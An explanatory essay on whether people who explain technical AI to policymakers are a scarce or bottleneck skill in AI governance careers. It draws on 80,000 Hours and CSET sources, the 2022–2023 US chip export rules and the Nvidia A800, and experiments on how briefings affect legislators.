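# Explaining technical AI to policymakers as a scarce skill in AI governance careers

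## Who said that translators are scarce, and what exactly did they claim?

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of designing them. Most policymakers who decide on these rules are generalists. Members of the US Congress rely on staffers, who read, advise and draft for a legislator or committee and cover AI along with many other subjects. For help, they turn to companies, academics and think tanks, which are research organisations outside government that study policy to inform decisions.

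Since about 2017, several people in AI policy have said that this arrangement lacks people who understand both how AI works and how government makes decisions. Such people do technical–policy translation, which means explaining technical facts about AI accurately, in terms relevant to a decision a policymaker has to make, and taking the policymaker's questions back to technical people. A translator is anyone whose job consists largely of this work, whatever their job title.

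Two organisations appear repeatedly in the history of the idea. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, opened in 2019 to study how AI and similar technologies affect national security. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that uses articles, a job board and a podcast to advise people on careers that do a lot of good.

The claim comes in four versions of increasing strength. The weakest is that translators are hard to recruit, which could be true merely because government pays badly or hires slowly. A stronger version is that there are too few translators to meet demand across all employers. The third is that translation is among the most useful skills in AI governance, which doesn't follow from scarcity, since many rare skills are of little use. The strongest is that translation is the bottleneck skill, the one whose shortage limits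 results most, so that one more translator would help more than one more lawyer or researcher. Someone choosing a career could reasonably ignore a recruiting difficulty, but a true bottleneck would be a reason to change plans.

### First statements, 2017 to 2019

Matheny (2017) made an early version of this claim in a talk on government careers for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. At the time, Jason Matheny directed IARPA, the agency that funds new technology for the US intelligence services. He said that the officials whose careers were worth imitating were scientists and engineers as often as lawyers, but that the intersection of policy and technology was "extremely difficult to recruit for".

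Matheny's 2017 complaint is a believable one from a hiring manager, but it supports only the claim about recruiting. His talk was not about AI in particular. It covered vaccines, animal welfare, nuclear weapons and synthetic biology, and he told students they could take up the science policy of nearly any of these and find the field uncrowded. He also did not mention explaining things to officials. The IARPA staff he described at most length were programme managers, typically scientists in their thirties who spend a few years deciding how to invest tens of millions of dollars in research. He said that government had trouble filling some fairly junior posts too, so part of the difficulty may have had little to do with combining two kinds of knowledge.

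80,000 Hours was describing the gap differently at the time. Its archive page *Long-term AI policy* lists the first episode of its podcast, from 6 June 2017, under a title about the world's "desperate need for AI strategists and policy experts". Strategists were people who could work out which questions mattered in a field that had barely formed. In January 2019 the organisation published Niel Bowerman's *Working in US AI policy*. The text as revised in July 2023 has a section on a skills shortage in the US government, based on conversations with senior staff in governments and AI companies and on complaints from conference speakers. Bowerman guessed that much of the demand was for machine learning engineers and other specialists, and added that policy practitioners with technical knowledge "also seem to be in demand". The article also gives a rough estimate of how many people it would be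 good to have in the field, as distinct from the number employers are trying to hire. At least 20 senior offices would probably deal with advanced AI, and a typical entrant has perhaps a 10% chance of reaching one, so about 200 people might usefully start down the path.

Matheny had become the founding director of CSET. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he said the center started with AI because policymakers had grown steadily more interested over four years, demand for policy analysis had grown much faster than supply, and think tanks were struggling to keep up. He also recalled that in government he had to decide which technologies the country should develop and which it should guard against, usually with less data and analysis than he wanted. Sometimes there was no time, sometimes he couldn't reach the relevant expertise, and sometimes technologists and analysts were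 working too far apart.

Matheny was claiming that supply lags demand, and he had been on the demand side himself. He was also making the case for the centre he had just founded. The shortage he described was of analysis, which a few dozen good analysts could in principle supply without ever briefing anyone. Time pressure would remain whoever was available. Only his remark about technologists and analysts working apart comes close to the idea of a missing translator.

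Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, said there was "huge room for translators", meaning people who can explain technical AI to policymakers. He was speaking on *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a March 2019 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded on the day OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. Clark counted himself as a translator and spent about half his time talking to policymakers and others about technical trends in AI and their likely effects.

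Clark argued that technology companies usually deal with government through a policy person, typically a lobbyist or former politician, who consults a technical person, possibly at the company's head office. In his account, neither is as well informed as they could be, because the technical person has little idea how Washington or Brussels makes decisions and the policy person lacks a deep grasp of the technology, especially where it is heading. If a staffer wants to know whether a planned rule will still make sense in three years, for example, the lobbyist can't tell, and the engineer who might have a view doesn't know which details of the rule matter.

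Clark's remedy was for the same person to understand both the technology and the policy. He would offer to talk to policymakers about a technology and the areas it might affect over the next four or five years. He said policy people think over roughly that period but rarely hear a coherent technical account of it. He also said that staffers in every country he had visited had mentioned needing more to read on AI. He recommended starting newsletters for them, though he admitted he was biased because he wrote one himself.

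"Huge room" did not mean that Clark ranked translators above other needs. The host, Robert Wiblin, had asked whether AI policy was still mostly research or had moved on to changing things. Amanda Askell, a colleague of Clark's, answered that there was huge room for growth in both, and Clark then added translators to the list. In the full 80,000 Hours transcript, a third OpenAI guest, Miles Brundage, remarks that many people who do "policy" were already busy getting policymakers up to speed on what AI is. His remark is compatible with Clark's if the shortage was of people who could do this with real knowledge of both sides, which matches Clark's playbook argument. Clark therefore supports the claim that supply lags demand, but he draws on experience and gives no numbers.

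Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, made the most explicit of the early statements. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) asked her why universities, think tanks and government had put so little into thinking about AI's wider implications. She cited tight money and time, and also "a real lack" of people who understood both the technical and the policy side. She described the missing person as someone who knew machine learning in enough detail and could also talk to an undersecretary of defense in that official's language, with a grasp of the official's daily concerns. CSET's two main goals were to produce research and recommendations and to train people of this kind for government posts.

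Toner told listeners that very few people were skilled on both sides, but also that there weren't many jobs specifically on AI and security, a point that later retellings of the shortage tend to omit. She expected the number of jobs to grow and advised people to be ready when it did. With so few vacancies, her case that supply lagged demand rested on the many officials in Washington who wanted to understand AI and couldn't easily tell good analysis from bad, rather than on job advertisements.

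These sources are also not independent of one another. Matheny and Toner were both building CSET, with the help of a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, where Toner used to work. Wiblin told listeners at the start of the episode that CSET's biggest donor also supported 80,000 Hours. Their statements may still be true, but they are weaker evidence than the same remarks from people without such ties.

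### From interviews to career advice, 2024 to 2026

80,000 Hours appealed directly to people with technical backgrounds in a March 2024 newsletter that became *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI*. It told them that if they assumed research on making AI systems safe was their main way to help, they might be underrating what they could do in policy. Experts working in Washington had said that fairly modest credentials, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science, could be highly sought after in policy roles.

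That appeal contains little about explanation. The organisation valued technical knowledge for understanding where AI was going and for designing and carrying out policies. Someone could do all of that while working only with equally technical colleagues. The organisation was describing a shortage of technical people in policy, a larger group than translators.

By 2026, when it published the career review *Technical governance*, 80,000 Hours had made translation part of its pitch for the field. Technical governance is the part of AI governance that needs technical work, such as testing models or setting thresholds for computer chips, and the review opens with an example of a threshold that went wrong. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain level of performance. Policymakers had agreed on what they wanted, but whether the rule achieved it depended on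 a technical detail. Within months, the chipmaker Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip of the same underlying design, with one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold.

Several experts told 80,000 Hours that anyone who can serve as a "bridge" from the technical side to the policy side has "one of the most useful skills in this career". The ability to "translate" is among the requirements for pretty much any role in technical governance, because most decision-makers are smart but lack specialist knowledge. They want someone who can clearly explain, for example, why it is hard to protect a trained model from theft to a senator's staffer or a reporter. 80,000 Hours thinks that for many jobs, explaining well often matters more than being at the frontier of research.

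This supports the claim that translation is among the most useful skills, but only in technical governance, which is what "this career" refers to. Lawyers, diplomats or campaigners may need other things more. 80,000 Hours also says that supply lags demand, with far more open roles than people qualified to fill them, but it gives no count of either. The people it means can read a machine learning paper, understand a hardware supply chain or assess a report on a model's abilities, and not all of them need to be good at explaining.

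Toner's more recent remarks also support the usefulness of explaining. In a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she called the centre's explainers "surprisingly impactful" and gave a concrete example. A government agency was deciding whether to use the term "generative AI", "large language models" or "foundation models" in an influential policy document, and it told CSET that an explainer on the differences between them had directly shaped its choice. This is a single case, told by the head of the organisation that wrote the explainer.

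### Has anyone called it the bottleneck?

In 2019, Wiblin asked Clark what the biggest bottlenecks to progress in the field were. Clark wanted large, somewhat academic institutions devoted to AI policy, with links to governments in several parts of the world. These would make coordination easier and give newcomers a natural way into the field. Askell named the lack of teaching material. Neither mentioned translators in their answers, though Clark had spoken in favour of them earlier in the conversation.

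Clark's other remarks weigh against treating translation as the skill to maximise. He thought Bowerman's article undervalued deep skill in specific areas of government such as defense, and Bowerman largely agreed, at least for the United States. Clark mostly favoured government when asked whether a person should join OpenAI or the US government. He said AI companies wanted more people in government who would not need "quite as much translation", and that hundreds more of them would make a dramatic difference. On this view, translation is partly extra work that companies do because government knows so little, and the better solution is to have knowledgeable people inside government.

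In 2025, 80,000 Hours asked Toner, by then CSET's interim executive director, about talent bottlenecks in Washington. She did not single out one bottleneck, but hoped for people who combine a basic understanding of AI with almost any other expertise, such as economics, history or accounting. She thought computer scientists who come in and learn the policy side were "a bit overrated". This differs noticeably from her emphasis in 2019. She also said the field was much more crowded than when CSET began, and took a little of the credit for that.

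She said she still enjoyed translating between the people in the Bay Area who worry about existential risk and the more staid national security community in Washington, and she saw great value in introductions that assume no prior knowledge. Many people in Washington, she said, had never heard certain arguments about AI because those arguments circulated in closed social circles. She added that policymakers often talk to companies because companies can explain how the technology works, and that a think tank can offer the same depth without a commercial interest to promote. If she is right about that, independent translators may be harder to find than translators in general.

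80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* does use the word "bottleneck", but to say that implementation is often a bigger one than good ideas. A translator might help with implementation, as the chip case suggests, but so might an experienced civil servant. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, the November 2025 guide that replaced Bowerman's article, is mostly about which institutions to work in.

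The statement closest to the strongest claim is on the personal website of Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He calls making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people the greatest challenge of the 21st century. That audience is far wider than policymakers, and newsletters or better public measurements of AI might serve it as well as people explaining AI in meetings would. Clark's claim is about how much understanding matters, so someone could accept it and still think the world already has enough translators.

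## What does a translator do, and in which jobs?

Translation starts from a decision that someone in government has to make. A clear lecture on neural networks is little help to a staffer who must say by Friday whether a bill's definition is too broad. The work has five steps:

1. Find out what decision the policymaker faces, including the options and the deadline.
2. Pick the few technical facts that could change the decision.
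3. State those facts in plain words, and say how sure experts are of them.
4. Say what each option would do in practice, including how companies would respond.
5. Take the policymaker's answer and any new questions back to technical people.

The US chip export rule of October 2022, which 80,000 Hours uses to argue for technical governance, shows what these steps involve.

### The chip rule and the A800

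The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips to China, to limit China's use of AI and supercomputers for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The drafters had to specify which chips were covered using numerical thresholds, so that exporters could classify their products.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied its new control to a chip only if the chip met both a performance test and a transfer test.

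For the performance test, an exporter multiplies the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. The threshold is 4,800. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the multiplication puts both on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

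The transfer test covers the total rate at which data moves between the chip and other chips, not counting transfers to and from its working memory. The threshold is 600 gigabytes per second. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections make a chip less useful for training.

Nvidia's A100 was a widely used chip for training AI. Its data sheet lists 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second. It also lists 600 gigabytes per second for NVLink, which connects the chip to other Nvidia chips, and 64 for PCIe, which connects it to the rest of the computer. The figures for the A800, the version Nvidia made for China, come from a server maker's product guide, Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*.

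| | Threshold | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (trillion operations per second × bits) | 4,800 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 |
| Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 600 + 64 = 664 | 400 + 64 = 464 |
| Covered by the 2022 control? | Must meet both | Yes | No |

The A800 did as many operations as the A100 and exceeded the performance threshold, but its transfer rate was 136 gigabytes per second below the threshold for transfer. Lenovo Press says the two chips differ only in NVLink speed. Nvidia confirmed the A800 about a month after the rule came out. According to Euronews (2022), the company said that production had begun in the third quarter, that the chip met the government's "clear test", and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

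A newcomer can get even the arithmetic wrong. Nvidia's data sheet also gives a figure of 1,248 trillion 8-bit operations, which applies only to "sparse" calculations, where the chip can skip many zeros. The rule requires the lower, "dense" figure. A chip with 400 trillion dense operations scores 3,200 and falls below the threshold, but someone who used the sparse figure, which is twice as high, would get 6,400 and think the rule covered the chip.

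### What a translator could have told the drafters

The most useful warning would have been that the rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing a chip's connections without changing the processor.

A translator would also have had to admit uncertainty about how much slower connections lengthen training, since that depends on the model and on how engineers divide the work between chips. The drafters could still have compared their options. If they kept both tests, a nearly identical chip could go on sale. Lowering only the performance threshold would not have helped, because the A800 would still have fallen below the threshold in the transfer test. Dropping the transfer test would have brought the A800 under the rule, along with some powerful gaming chips that the government did not want to control, so the rule would have needed an exemption for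 those.

The drafters may have heard all this. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the 2022 rule a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it said it had consulted its technical advisory committees, through which it hears from industry, before issuing the original. It also said that national security required it to move fast, and that it had issued the rule in interim form because it knew there might be unintended effects. The A800 is good evidence that one technical detail can undo much of a rule, but weaker evidence that a shortage of translators was to blame.

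### How the 2023 revision closed the gap

The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 public comments on the 2022 controls. One commenter complained that only a small group of people with expertise in both export law and semiconductors could fully understand the controls. The bureau disagreed, but simplified the text anyway. Another commenter pointed out that the industry has no consistent definition of an "operation". The bureau accepted this and worked with one of its technical committees on a more exact measure, "total processing performance", which is 4,992 for both the A100 and A800 chips. In this last step of translation, questions about a policy go back to people who know the technology.

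The bureau had also learned that some chips outside the rule could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a press release of 17 October, announced that it was dropping the transfer test. Under the revised rule, a data-centre chip faces the strictest controls if it has either:

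- total processing performance of 4,800 or more, or
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The A800's 4,992 is enough by itself to meet the first condition. Lenovo listed the chip as withdrawn nine days after the announcement.

Performance density is a chip's total processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. The bureau added it to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips instead. Suppose Nvidia had cut the A800 design into three equal chips. Each would score 1,664 for total processing performance, far below 4,800, but would also have a third of the area, so the density would not change. Nvidia gives the area of the A100's silicon as 826 square millimetres, which makes the density about 6.04, and the rule would still cover all three chips. Four equal chips would score 1,248 each and fall outside the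 rule. However, CSET points out in its plain-language guide to the revision that chips mounted on the same circuit board count together, so a company could not avoid the rule by putting the four pieces back on one board.

When a commenter asked how to calculate the transfer rate, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it "retains this parameter". But the new thresholds contain no transfer rate, and the bureau said in its press release that it had removed the parameter. A staffer who found only the reply would have briefed their boss incorrectly about the revision.

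### Where the controls stand in late 2026

One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese customers could avoid the controls by renting computing power in other countries. The bureau answered in 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close this gap, according to 80,000 Hours.

A Commerce Department interim rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule targets Chinese companies that rent processors they cannot legally buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.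 Officials had understood the problem for at least three years by then, so a lack of explanation can't account for most of the delay.

Thresholds also determine only which sales need permission. Three people with knowledge of the matter said in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the A100, more quickly.

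### The "advanced statistics" test

Some translation needs no figures. In 2019 Toner testified to a congressional commission studying risks from US engagement with China. She told Wiblin and Harris that parts of government thought of AI as something like a rocket, an object to keep safely inside the country's borders. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether the sentence still made sense, an idea she thought she had got from Ryan Calo of the University of Washington.

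"We must stop advanced statistics from leaving the country" sounds absurd, because researchers publish their methods and anyone can download the tools. Toner also explained that such a policy, by limiting immigration or what foreign researchers could work on, would probably send some of the best researchers to Canada, Britain or their home countries, which would make it harder for the United States to keep developing the technology.

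The substitution misleads when a proposal is about something more specific than the whole field. Toner said that a single machine learning model, or a dataset for training a critical system, was more like a particular application that a country might keep secret. A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can guard and a thief can copy, so a proposal to protect it makes sense even though one to protect statistics does not. Chips are physical goods, so the substitution doesn't count against the 2022 rule either. Its usefulness also depends on how open the field is, and the leading AI companies now keep far more of their methods private than they did in 2019.

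### Five kinds of job

Legislative staffers and fellows produce memos, hearing questions and draft text. A policy fellowship is a funded, fixed-term placement in government or a think tank, often for people from technical fields. Christopher Soghoian, a computer security researcher, joined Senator Ron Wyden's office through the TechCongress fellowship and advised on privacy and surveillance. The public rarely sees who did this work. The China commission's questions impressed Toner, because it is easy to ask slightly misinformed ones that nobody can answer properly. She suspected the commissioners had very good staff.

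Technical advisers in agencies help write definitions and thresholds, then explain them to the people who must follow them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 chip rule names Aaron Amundson, director of the bureau's Information Technology Controls Division, as the contact for questions. Exporters and others submitted more than 100 questions before a public briefing on the 2022 rule, and the speaker warned that there wouldn't be time for all of them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

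At a think tank, the audience is wider and the product is usually a report or a briefing. Toner's work at CSET is one example. In its guide to the 2023 chip rule, CSET checked more than 100 chips against the new thresholds and explained the legal categories through specific cases. For example, the government would probably refuse a licence to send Nvidia's H100 chip to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but would probably approve one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. These cases show policymakers that the location of the buyer's headquarters matters as well as the chip's destination.

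Policy staff at AI companies brief officials and comment on proposed rules, as Clark did at OpenAI. They also tell engineers and managers what governments are likely to require. 80,000 Hours thinks decisions inside these companies can affect which models they release and how much they tell regulators, so a translator's most important audience may sometimes be their own employer.

Newsletter writers reach the most people but know the least about what each reader has to decide. Clark's newsletter, *Import AI*, summarises technical research for a general audience. It can help a staffer recognise an important development, but someone else usually has to work out what it means for a particular bill. Some nonprofits, such as the Civic AI Security Program, reach a similarly broad audience with live demonstrations of what AI systems can do.

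### Translators have interests

Each of these people may choose facts that suit their employer or funder. Nvidia's statement about the A800 appears to have been accurate, but the part that Euronews quoted left out that the chip did as many operations as the A100. An official who relied on it would have learned that the chip passed the government's test, but not whether the test was any good. The bureau's advisory committees have a similar problem, because the people who know most about chips often work for companies that sell them. So does Clark when he explains AI to governments that may regulate his company.

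Toner has offered think tanks' lack of chips or models to sell as a reason to trust them, but they still need money. CSET's founding grant was the largest Open Philanthropy had made at the time. 80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is also Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, so the same donor has paid both to train translators and to encourage people to become them.

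Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased algorithms. They also worried about support for licensing rules that could protect leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or select people for their views on long-term risk.

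That reply addresses the suspicion that Horizon tells fellows what to say, but a donor that cares about certain risks may still attract applicants who already share its concerns. A staffer can check the A800 arithmetic against public data sheets in a few minutes, but will find it harder to notice that a translator has left out an important question. The best protection is probably to ask someone with a different funder.

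## Is explanation what policymakers lack most?

Anyone who says policymakers need more people to explain technical AI is claiming both that too few people can do this work and that their explanations change officials' decisions.

### How scarce are translators?

80,000 Hours gives no figures for the shortage it describes. Studies of job advertisements might help measure it. CSET has described one paper as the first large-scale analysis of the AI ethics and governance skills that employers want, but a study of employers in general can't show how hard it is for a Senate committee to hire.

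Congress has fewer people to explain issues to its members than it used to. According to the R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*, committees have 33% fewer staff than in 1994, and the agencies that do research for members have 39% fewer. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional staffers said access to good nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. These figures cover every subject Congress deals with, so they show a general lack of expertise, not a particular lack of people who can explain AI.

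The evidence on AI specifically is mostly testimony. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, from 2026, quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, on a "dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right". He said staffers tell him their boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no other direction. Hammond's organisation trains such staffers, so he has some interest in saying there is a shortage. The staffers in his example also lack a goal, and an explanation isn't much use to them until they have one.

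A post can stay empty because the salary is too low, even if many people have the skill. Suppose a congressional office offers $90,000 for an adviser who could earn $300,000 at an AI company. The office may get no suitable applicants although thousands of people could do the job. A higher salary would end that shortage, but if almost nobody could do the job, someone would have to train more people. 80,000 Hours says that the pay gap with industry widens with seniority, so offices probably find experienced people hardest to hire. The British government seems to have seen pay as an obstacle too, since it exempted its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, from the usual limits on civil service pay.

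Fellowships give a partial test, because a funder pays the salary and the office gets the person free. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, offers stipends for 2027 equivalent to $78,000 a year for early-career fellows and $100,600 for mid-career fellows (America's Future, 2026). Travis Moore of TechCongress said in an older interview, New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*, that the programme typically got 200 to 300 applications per cycle. Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* reports that it placed 15 fellows in January 2026. If applications have held steady, that is 13 to 20 applications per place. Many applicants may be unsuitable, and the programme has widened its idea of a technologist to include journalists, geneticists and economists. Still, plenty of people seem willing to do the work at these salaries.

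Offices want them too, at least when they cost nothing. Horizon (2026), whose fellowship also covers AI, says that it matches nearly 100% of its fellows with a host and that most receive several offers. But by mid-2025, only 30 of the 123 fellows TechCongress had placed had become full-time congressional staff after their funding ended. Some of the others may have preferred different work, and some offices may have had no salary to offer.

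These numbers fit a shortage of paid posts at least as well as a shortage of people. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Congress did so until the 1990s through the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it. One of Hammond's colleagues thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, set up a smaller substitute in 2019 that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kosar says that Congress could fund much more, but that voters tend to think it is already overstaffed.

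The distinction matters to someone choosing a career. A newcomer with the right skills would find work easily if qualified people were scarce, but if funded posts are scarce, they face stiff competition however badly Congress needs the help.

### Four experiments with legislators

The second claim, that explanation changes decisions, is easier to test because researchers can give information to some legislators and not to others. Only one of the four experiments below was about AI.

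In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email all US state legislators, about 7,300 people. They randomly assigned some legislators to receive expert information with fact sheets and others to receive a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also differed in whether they stressed economic competition or ethics. All invited the legislators to a webinar.

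The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories did better. These increases are relative, so if 10% of the control group had responded, the rates for the other two groups would be 12.8% and 13.4%. Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

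A click shows that someone in the office paid attention, but not that they understood the material, that the legislator heard about it or that anyone voted differently. The result is also weaker evidence against experts than it looks, because a translator can tell stories too. The Williams case, for example, conveys the technical fact that facial recognition can pick out the wrong person. The experiment does count against the idea that legislators will engage with AI only if someone sends them technical information.

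*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) measured bill cosponsorship, which is much closer to a decision. Adam Zelizer became an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed about 75 legislators, each on four bills drawn at random. They got about a page of research on each bill and roughly 15 minutes of discussion, he told Grossmann (2022) in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. He then compared how often legislators cosponsored the bills he had briefed them on with how often they cosponsored the others.

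Briefings raised cosponsorship by 60% over the usual rate. Zelizer also put the effect at about one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators he talked to, which he called relatively modest. Together, the two figures imply a rise from roughly 8% to 13%. He gave a critical briefing on one bill that had a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard it were less likely to cosponsor the bill and less likely to vote for it. Of the results in these experiments, this is the most similar to warning an official about a faulty chip threshold, but it comes from only one bill.

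Briefings also influenced legislators who hadn't attended but shared an office with someone who had. When Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016, he estimated that the effect on an office mate was about 60% as large as the effect on the legislator he had briefed. A translator may therefore influence more people than they meet. But the bills were obscure and uncontroversial, and he expected less spillover on prominent issues, where legislators already know more. He also found that briefings persuaded only legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, so better information widened the gap between them and the rest.

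A trial in the US Congress tested a service closer to translation, because it began by asking staffers what they needed. For *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups in 2019. In one group, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration asked staffers about their goals in child and family policy, matched them with suitable researchers and arranged meetings. The other group received publicly available research materials.

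About six months later, staffers who had used the service rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues. They did not rate it more valuable for directly shaping policy, which is the purpose of translation. However, 23% more of the offices in this group introduced bills containing language about research. That measure is generous, because it counted bills that merely called for a new study, and a bill that is introduced may never pass.

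In the fourth trial, reported in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) sent each of 3,034 state legislators up to 75 emails with research summaries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Compared with 1,016 legislators who got none of the emails, they published 24% more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19. The trial didn't measure legislators' decisions, so those who got the emails may have governed no differently.

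Zelizer's experiment is the best evidence that explanation can change what legislators do, but it changed the behavior of only about one in 20. None of these trials tested whether a translator can improve an AI bill, or whether an agency drafts better rules after a briefing.

### What else could be holding policy back?

Kumar Garg, who worked in the White House science office and now runs programmes at Renaissance Philanthropy, thinks the important skill is understanding other people's incentives. He told Schneider, in *Doing Big Things in Policy*, that he saw "no good correlation" between how good people in that office were at science and how good they were at policymaking. The good policymakers worked out why a colleague was resisting an idea and how to bring that person along. Garg gave White House speechwriters striking facts to win their support, and he showed the communications team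 a picture of the president in front of a wind turbine before mentioning the policy. He also got coffee with the budget examiner who wrote the first draft of an agency's budget, and learned that this work started in spring, months before most people thought about it.

Garg compared only people who already had jobs in a science office, and he doesn't discuss how this limits his observation. Presumably all of them knew a good deal of science. Height might predict little about success among professional basketball players, but that wouldn't mean height is useless in basketball. He may be right that extra technical skill adds little beyond a certain point, but an office with no technical knowledge would still do badly.

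Remco Zwetsloot, who leads Horizon, relayed a former fellow's description of a staffer's job as to "mobilize expertise", not to be the expert. Translation fits this description well, since a staffer who knows whom to call can do much of it without deep knowledge. Zwetsloot also called policy work "fundamentally talent-constrained", but said he couldn't name a problem that didn't need many more people. If every problem needs more people, that need is no reason to choose translation over other work.

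In its review of US government careers, 80,000 Hours ranks implementation above ideas as a bottleneck. Implementation here means getting details right, handling politics between agencies and drafting language that holds up. Someone who can explain technical AI could help with the details and the drafting, so explanation and implementation partly overlap. 80,000 Hours also says that relationship-building matters as much as expertise. Politicians don't have time to study every issue, so they rely on people they trust.

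The review's example is hard to place in either category. Congress passed major laws on opioids in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving deaths up. Deaths kept rising through 2022. Better forecasting might have helped, and so might giving officials the power to adapt the laws as the threat changed.

In 2019 Clark saw "huge room" for translators, but by 2025 he was writing about problems that more of them wouldn't obviously solve. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, calls AI policy "eschatological" when the people working on it believe that AI could literally end the world. He asks them to imagine a senior official who is already dealing with a war, inflation and terrorist plots. To learn about AI, the official has to give an exhausted staff more work. Some experts tell the staff that the technology is hype, others that it is important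 but government shouldn't regulate it, and others that it will probably kill everyone.

A translator can help by separating what these experts agree on from what they don't. They might all accept a model's test score but disagree about what models will do in three years. Explaining that disagreement won't resolve it, so the official still has to decide whose forecast to trust.

Acting is also difficult. In Clark's account, export controls anger a very large industry, and a new government institute takes people or money from other priorities. Voluntary commitments require negotiating with companies that have better information and more staff working on the subject, and legislation uses up political favours. Translators could reduce the companies' advantage in information but can do little about the other difficulties.

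Events can also persuade policymakers when years of explanation have not. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that most policymakers were hard to convince while AI still looked like an ordinary technology. Someone presumably still had to explain to officials what Mythos could do, but by then the officials were asking for an explanation.

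Congress has also stalled at a stage where lack of understanding is probably not the main obstacle. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Committee members apparently understood the bills well enough to approve them.

One reply is that translation can be necessary without being sufficient. One of Zelizer's bills would have stopped students in military training from losing part of a state scholarship because of their extra classes. It was easy to explain and likely to be popular, but it failed because it cost money. Officials had the political support and legal power for the 2022 chip rule, but a technical detail let the A800 through. A translator could have helped with the chip rule, but hardly with the scholarship bill. This is a good defence of the work,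 but anyone who makes it has to drop the claim that translation is *the* bottleneck, since what is missing changes from one decision to the next.

### Do chatbots make translators less scarce?

Explaining technical facts in plain words is the part of the job that AI models do most easily. A staffer can give a chatbot the 2022 chip rule and a data sheet and, in under a minute, get the A800 arithmetic with each term explained. If plain explanations were all that policymakers lacked, the shortage would be nearly over.

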